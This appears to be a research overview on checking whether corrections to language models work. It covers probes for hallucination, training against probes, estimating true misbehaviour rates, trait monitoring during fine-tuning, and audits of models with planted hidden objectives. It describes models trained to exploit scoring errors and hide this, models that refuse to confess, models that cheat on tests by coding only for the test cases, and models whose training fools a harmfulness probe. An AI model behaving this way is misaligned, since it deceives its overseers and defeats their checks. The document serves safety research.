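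Of the hallucinations caught, the model replaced 22% with correct information, properly retracted 36% and handled 42% badly, for instance by correcting the wrong detail. Multiplying the recall (0.56) by the share replaced or retracted (0.58) gives an estimate that about 32% of all hallucinations were resolved. Prasad and colleagues multiply the same quantities in their own total, but the result is approximate. Recall is a share of the hallucinations that Gemini found, while the other rates are shares of the probe's correct flags, and one flag can cover more than one hallucination.

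| Outcome | Number per answer | Share of the 9.6 hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Missed by the probe | 4.2 | 44% |
| Caught, but handled badly | 2.3 | 24% |
| Retracted | 1.9 | 20% |
| Replaced with correct information | 1.2 | 12% |

A retraction is a limited success, because the false sentence stays in the answer, followed by the withdrawal. In one published example, the model wrote that the European Commission had blocked a deal between Siemens and Alstom in 2005, though the correct year is 2019. The model then added that it wasn't aware of such a decision in 2005 and advised the user to check. Gemini graded this as a correct retraction, but the user doesn't learn the right year.

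Training also made the probe's false alarms more harmful. When the probe flagged a true claim, the untrained model kept the claim in 29–44% of cases, depending on the run, but the trained model almost never did. This is because the model got no reward for maintaining a claim but did get one for a convincing correction or retraction.

At the measured precision, correction still does more good than harm, resolving about 3.1 hallucinations and altering about 0.9 true claims per answer. If each altered claim counts as one new error, as in the paper's formula, the direct benefit disappears once precision falls below about 63%. A single bad retraction can also affect more than one claim. In about 3% of answers, an early mistake disrupted the rest. Asked about the US Supreme Court case *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, the model wrongly said it knew of no such case, then kept describing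 the case and retracting what it had just written.

In answers without inserted passages, hallucinations of the kind the probe catches fell by 12% after training, while those of the kind it misses fell by 6.5%. The difference is small, but it has the same direction in all three runs and is consistent with the correction working best on hallucinations the probe can detect.

Gemini 2.5 Pro both labelled the probes' training data and graded the final answers, with the same prompts and search tools, so its errors could inflate all of these figures. If it wrongly marks true claims about obscure court cases as unsupported, the probe learns to flag them, the model learns to retract them, and the evaluation counts each retraction as a success. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that reusing the grader makes most labels consistent by construction. They checked more than 500 examples by hand with independent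 searches, but don't say how many were wrong.

Other abilities changed little. Scores on nine of ten standard benchmarks moved by a point or less, and MMLU fell from 69.2% to 67.2%. In a blind comparison by Gemini, the trained model's ordinary answers won 50.9% of the time.

Prasad and colleagues also fine-tuned the model directly on the labelled passages used to train the two reward probes. With the same monitoring, this gave a total reduction of 39%, but answers without inserted passages barely improved. This single run suggests that the probes helped more as a reward than their labels did as training examples.

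### Should developers train on internal signals at all?

Training a model on a probe's score can make the probe less reliable. Some safety researchers therefore want developers to keep interpretability tools out of training and use them only to examine finished models. Goodfire, where Prasad's team and Aranguri work, is linked to both experiments above and has become the focus of this dispute.

Goodfire, which wants developers to choose what a model learns from each example, cites the hallucination work as evidence that the feared damage is avoidable. The reward from the frozen copy kept working over billions of tokens of reinforcement learning, and the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model. Goodfire accepts that training on interpretability tools is in tension with using them as an independent check. It suggests training with tools that take little compute, such as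 SAEs, and testing with slower, more powerful ones. It calls this and other solutions hypothetical so far, and concedes that tools built on the same assumptions could fail together.

Neel Nanda (2026), who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, argues more cautiously in an essay that researchers should find out what these methods do, without claiming that AI companies should adopt them. Some training goals are hard to express through behaviour alone, such as getting a model to act well for reasons other than having noticed a test. Training on behaviour also optimises an imperfect measure, and Nanda sees no reason in principle to allow that but rule out training on internal signals. He thinks the risk depends on the purpose. Teaching a model a tidier coding style seems to him less likely to harm later audits than training it to be safe. He also doubts that there are many good detection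 tools to damage yet, since he doesn't trust any existing lie detector.

Critics answered him in the discussion under the essay. One argued that training on internal signals differs from training on behaviour because it leaves less to check afterwards. A developer who trains only on behaviour can still examine the model's written reasoning, and then its activations. Once the developer has trained on the activations too, a reading that shows no problem could mean either that the model has improved or that the instrument no longer works. The same critic expected companies to adopt any useful method unless someone had already shown that it did damage, although the burden of proof should be on those who want to use it.

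Nanda replied that interpretability covers many tools, and that losing one doesn't mean losing them all. He also thought outsiders could easily test for damage and should prioritize doing so. Another commenter noted that a conventional reward model is in effect a probe on a language model's last layer, and that years of training with such models had not obviously harmed interpretability.

Later experiments give Nanda's side some support. In the Goodfire paper *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report that the properties they trained on mostly remained readable afterwards. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), from an academic group in Zurich and Tübingen, found that training on probe signals can make a model less harmful and more honest while a newly trained probe still detects both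 properties. Both papers also found conditions in which the original probe became untrustworthy, so a developer can't assume that a probe still works after it has been used in training.

These results don't fully answer the critics, who want a detector that had no part in training and that developers have good reason to trust. A new probe needs reliable labels. Researchers can get them for hallucinations by searching the web, but they can't look up whether a model answered honestly because it aims to be honest or because it aims for approval. If training made a probe for that difference unreliable, a developer would have no comparable way to find out.

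## How can developers check whether the model's goals have changed?

After a correction, a probe usually flags fewer of the model's answers. The model may be misbehaving less, or training may have shifted its activations so that the probe no longer detects the misbehaviour. Developers can't use the number of flags to tell which happened, and it is even harder to establish whether a goal has changed.

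### From flagged answers to bad answers

Epidemiologists face the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Let ρ be the true share of bad answers and ρ* the share that the probe flags. The probe's sensitivity α is its hit rate, and its specificity β is the share of harmless answers it leaves unflagged. The flags are a mixture of hits and false alarms:

ρ* = αρ + (1 − β)(1 − ρ)

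Solving for ρ gives a formula known as the Rogan-Gladen estimator:

ρ = (ρ* + β − 1) / (α + β − 1)

The denominator is again Youden's J. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) notes that the formula fails when J is zero.

Suppose a probe has a specificity of 0.99, and its flags fall from 6% of answers to 2% after training:

| | Flagged | Sensitivity | True rate |
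|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6% | 0.6 | 8.5% |
| After training, same sensitivity | 2% | 0.6 | 1.7% |
| After training, lower sensitivity | 2% | 0.2 | 5.3% |

If sensitivity fell to about 0.13, the flag rate would drop from 6% to 2% without any change in the model's behaviour. If specificity fell from 0.99 to 0.98, the remaining flags could all be false alarms.

The formula therefore needs error rates that hold for the model after training. *From case counts to probability sampling*, a simulation study of pandemic surveillance, calls this condition "constant test characteristics". Measuring the error rates again requires labelled cases, and small samples give imprecise estimates. In Edwards and colleagues' example, 5.3% of 225 pregnant participants tested positive for HIV. The corrected estimate was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The standard error was this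 large mostly because the specificity was estimated from only 32 people without HIV.

A developer could have the same difficulty. Suppose they measure the probe's new sensitivity of 0.2 on 100 bad answers and its specificity on 1,000 harmless ones, then apply it to 10,000 answers. Their estimate that 5.3% of answers are bad would have a standard error of about 2.1 points. To find 100 bad answers in a random sample, they would have to read about 1,900 answers, and counting the bad ones in that sample would give the rate to within about half a point.

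The formula saves work mainly when bad answers are easy to produce, for example by telling the model to misbehave. But the probe may detect those answers more reliably than spontaneous ones. The developer would then overestimate the probe's sensitivity and underestimate the true rate of bad answers.

### How much does training change a probe?

How developers can check for changed goals depends heavily on whether the training pushed against the probe. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* reports a clear failure. The researchers trained two models, Mistral 7B and a version of Llama 3 8B that had lost its ability to refuse, so that a fixed harmfulness probe would give them lower scores. The probe's loss fell to zero, so it no longer flagged anything in the training answers. Yet the average harmfulness of the models' answers to test requests stayed above 0.40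 on a scale from 0 to 1. A probe with zero sensitivity and perfect specificity has a J of zero, so the formula can't recover the true rate.

Ordinary training can degrade a probe's performance much less. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each: the developer's chat model and a model that had learned to reason from text written by DeepSeek-R1. The direction separating harmful from harmless prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°, but the probes' AUROC on the kind of prompt they were trained on changed by no more than 0.027.

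A stable AUROC doesn't guarantee stable sensitivity and specificity, because AUROC measures only ranking. At their default thresholds, Tsatsos's probes wrongly flagged 29–42% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, and the same probes flagged 38–68% on the reasoning models. Sensitivity also depended on the prompts. On the same model, a threshold that caught 90% of harmful prompts in one collection caught only 19–34% in another. If specificity is 0.99, a developer who assumes a sensitivity of 0.9 when it is really 0.2 will report about a fifth of the true rate.

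*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) includes a check for such drift. The researchers fit a probe on the unmodified model, keep it only if it classifies its training examples well, and then run the same probe on each fine-tuned model's activations. If the statements used are labelled, this can show whether the probe has become less sensitive before anyone relies on its readings.

### What can each check establish?

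| Check | What a good result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Label a fresh random sample of answers | The behaviour is now rare on prompts like these | Behaviour on other prompts |
| Refit the probe after training | The model's activations still carry the property | Whether the model acts on it |
| Use a different method kept out of training | The lower reading isn't peculiar to the first probe | Errors that both methods share |
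| Test situations unlike the training data | The change extends beyond the trained cases | Situations nobody tried |
| Train further and watch for a return | The behaviour is hard to bring back | Other ways of bringing it back |

Fresh labels have to come from a random sample of the corrected model's own answers. If developers label only the flagged answers, they learn how many flags are right but not how many bad answers went unflagged. Someone also has to read the answers, because a lower harmfulness score can have an unexpected cause. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* reports that harmfulness fell when the probes were updated throughout training, but the models explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. When asked how to make a bomb, one model interpreted "bomb" as an excellent dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Many other answers, particularly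 from Mistral, were broken text.

Refitted probes separated harmful from harmless text in these models almost as well as before training, with AUROCs of 0.85–0.90 compared with 0.88–0.89. These scores show that the models still represent harmfulness when they process harmful text, which is useful for future monitoring. But the labelled texts came from an existing dataset, so the scores don't show whether the probes would detect the bad answers a model still gives. As with any probe, a control task helps to show what a refitted probe has learned.

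Behaviour in new situations is the most relevant evidence about a model's goals, provided the suspected goal and a simpler habit would lead to different behaviour there. Suppose a developer has trained an assistant to stop agreeing with false claims but suspects that it still seeks approval. They could test it with a user who gives praise whenever they are contradicted. An assistant that seeks approval would start disputing this user's true claims, while one with only a habit of agreeing would not. If the behaviour appears in none of 300 such conversations, its rate in conversations of that kind is probably below 1%. The rate could still be high on other prompts, such as those with triggers like the ones in *Conditional misalignment*.

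The training experiment with updated probes included this kind of test for honesty. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B using examples of lies told on instruction, then tested whether it contradicted its own stated beliefs under pressure. Its honesty score rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe. This is good evidence that the model's behaviour changed beyond the training examples, though it doesn't show whether the model now aims to be honest.

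Developers can test whether a correction lasts by training the model further. In BLOCK-EM's longer training runs, misalignment returned even though the activations of the penalised latents stayed low. Developers also need to run the same training on a model that never had the behaviour, because a few bad examples can teach almost any model to misbehave. If the corrected model relearns the behaviour much faster than the comparison model learns it, the correction probably left some of the cause in place.

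The study of updated probes tested a related attack, which removes refusal directions from the weights without further training. The attack raised the harmfulness score of ordinary Llama 3 8B from 0.09 to 0.76 but changed the corrected models' scores by at most 0.07. Those models hardly ever used explicit refusals, so the attack had little to remove. Retraining the corrected models on harmful answers would be a harder test.

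### Monitoring traits during fine-tuning

A developer can also check the model throughout training. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, did this every ten steps while fine-tuning four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Before training, they computed a direction in each model's activations for each of seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence. They obtained each direction much like a persona vector, by contrasting system prompts for and against the trait.

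They ran 115 neutral prompts through each checkpoint, or saved version of the model, and measured how far the average activation had moved along each of the seven directions. They then used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict the rate of misaligned answers from these seven measurements. They called a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6% of its answers to a separate set of questions were misaligned.

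They fitted this predictor on runs with four datasets and tested it on 468 checkpoints from three others, of which 217 were dangerous. The table compares it with other readings of the same models, including two of the predictors they fitted to SAE latents:

| Reading | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven traits | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| One persona vector for evil | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
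| SAE latents, fewest misses | 31.8% | 19.9% | 0.873 |
| SAE latents, highest AUROC | 41.9% | 2.0% | 0.975 |

Seven directions for unrelated concepts, such as humour and formality, missed 36.9% of the dangerous checkpoints, so the choice of traits mattered.

The comparison is a poor guide to what a good SAE could do. These SAEs had only 256 latents, far fewer than the entries in an activation, and took seconds to train on a small sample. An SAE that narrow probably mixes many features together through hedging. Even so, one predictor based on SAE latents ranked checkpoints almost as well as the trait monitor. Many of the predictor's misses must therefore have happened because its predicted rates were too low to cross the 6% threshold, not because the latents lacked the information.

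The trait monitor's sensitivity depended on how closely a new run resembled the calibration runs. Nghiem and colleagues calibrated it on LoRA fine-tuning. When they updated all the weights instead, it missed 21.7% of dangerous checkpoints, although its AUROC was still 0.93. A version calibrated on the four smaller models missed every dangerous checkpoint of Qwen 14B. Refitting it on Qwen 14B runs reduced the misses to 16.4%.

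It also missed every dangerous checkpoint when training started from a model that was already misaligned, perhaps because it measures change since the start of training. Recalibration didn't restore a comparably good balance of misses and false alarms. This case matters most for corrections, which start from a misaligned model.

Developers can use the monitor to decide when to run behavioural tests, under the conditions it was calibrated for. It takes little compute but rarely gives advance warning. Across 24 dangerous runs, the alarm came before the dangerous behaviour in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and later in four. Nghiem and colleagues also warn against treating the seven traits as separate measures of behaviour. A shift along the power-seeking direction helps to predict misaligned answers, but it doesn't show that the model has begun to seek power.

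### Audits of models with planted objectives

No one knows the true goals of an ordinary model, so researchers test their methods on models in which they have planted something to find. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in how it was scored and to conceal this objective. Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). With so few teams, a success rate anywhere from about 20% to 99% would fit the result.

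Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent so they could repeat the test many times. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, deferring to users who are wrong, and a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that show it or on invented documents that describe it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gave 56 models.

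The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and an audit succeeded if any of them was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times per model with each tool:

| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many varied prompts for the model to write the user's next message | 53.2% |
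| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. The agent received descriptions of latents active on 50 general prompts, after a filter removed those that looked like noise. These descriptions helped a lot in one case, where a model trained on documents was sceptical of AI regulation only when specific laws came up. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE added, because latents for AI governance led it to ask about policy. Three other tools each succeeded in 14 or 15 runs.

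In another case, the SAE gave a relevant clue that the agent couldn't use. The model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The descriptions of the active latents mentioned the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general coding questions. Steering towards honesty did worse than chat alone because the steered models often produced false confessions of misalignment, which the agent then followed up.

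A developer checking a correction needs to know how much to conclude from an audit that finds nothing. Suppose they think an unwanted goal is equally likely to be gone or to remain. If an audit would find a remaining goal 58% of the time and never reports one that isn't there, a clean result lowers the probability that the goal remains from 50% to 30%. On the hardest group of models, where the average success rate was 22.2%, a clean result would lower the probability only to 44%. The true figures would be less favourable, because the agent always made ten guesses and a developer wouldn't know which, if any, was right.

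### Do planted objectives resemble ordinary ones?

Planted behaviours could be easier to find than goals that arise in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues point to evidence that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model's activity, while a goal that develops over long and varied training may be more diffuse. Planted behaviours could also be harder to find, because these models were specifically trained not to confess, and an ordinary model might not have had that training.

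AuditBench's results suggest that an audit's chance of success depends heavily on how the behaviour arose. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded on 51.3% of audits in the easiest group of models and 22.2% in the hardest. Both groups had the same 14 behaviours and differed only in how the researchers had planted and concealed them. The success rate for goals that arise from ordinary training could therefore lie well outside this range.

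Many of the planted behaviours are also closer to habits than to goals. One model becomes more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Another tries to make users emotionally attached to it, which is closer to a goal, but an audit can succeed by naming the behaviour without showing that the model would pursue attachment by different means in different situations. Every model in AuditBench also still shows its behaviour clearly, whereas a partly successful correction may leave only a weak or rare version.

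### Do two instruments fail together?

A second instrument is most useful if it detects what the first one misses. If each misses a share *m* of bad cases and the correlation between their misses is *r*, the share that both miss is

m² + r m(1 − m)

If two checks each miss 40% of bad cases, the share that both miss is 16% when their errors are independent, 28% when the errors have a correlation of 0.5, and 40% when the checks always fail together.

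Shared training data can produce such a correlation. Tsatsos used the same collection to train a probe and a classifier that saw only the text of the prompts, and both did worse on an independent collection. Nghiem and colleagues calibrated six detectors on the same runs. In their tests with full fine-tuning, each detector missed 23 dangerous checkpoints for Llama and 8 for Gemma on a dataset of number sequences, but on a misinformation dataset the misses for Llama ranged from 3 to 39. The six detectors also used the same seven trait readings or a single summary of them, so the experiment can't separate the effect of shared calibration data from the effect of shared inputs.

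Auditing methods that gather different evidence can complement each other. In Sheshadri and colleagues' audits, an agent that could only chat with the model found a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs but deference to mistaken users in 17. When the agent also had summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated testing tool, it found animal welfare in 37 runs and deference in 41. If runs were independent, auditing a deferential model once with each method would detect the deference about 74% of the time, compared with 46% for two audits by chat alone.

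Different methods can still share a source of labels. In Prasad and colleagues' work, both the probes and the final grading relied on labels from Gemini. A second probe on another layer wouldn't reveal Gemini's mistakes if it learned from the same labels, but people could find them by checking a random sample of claims against independent sources.
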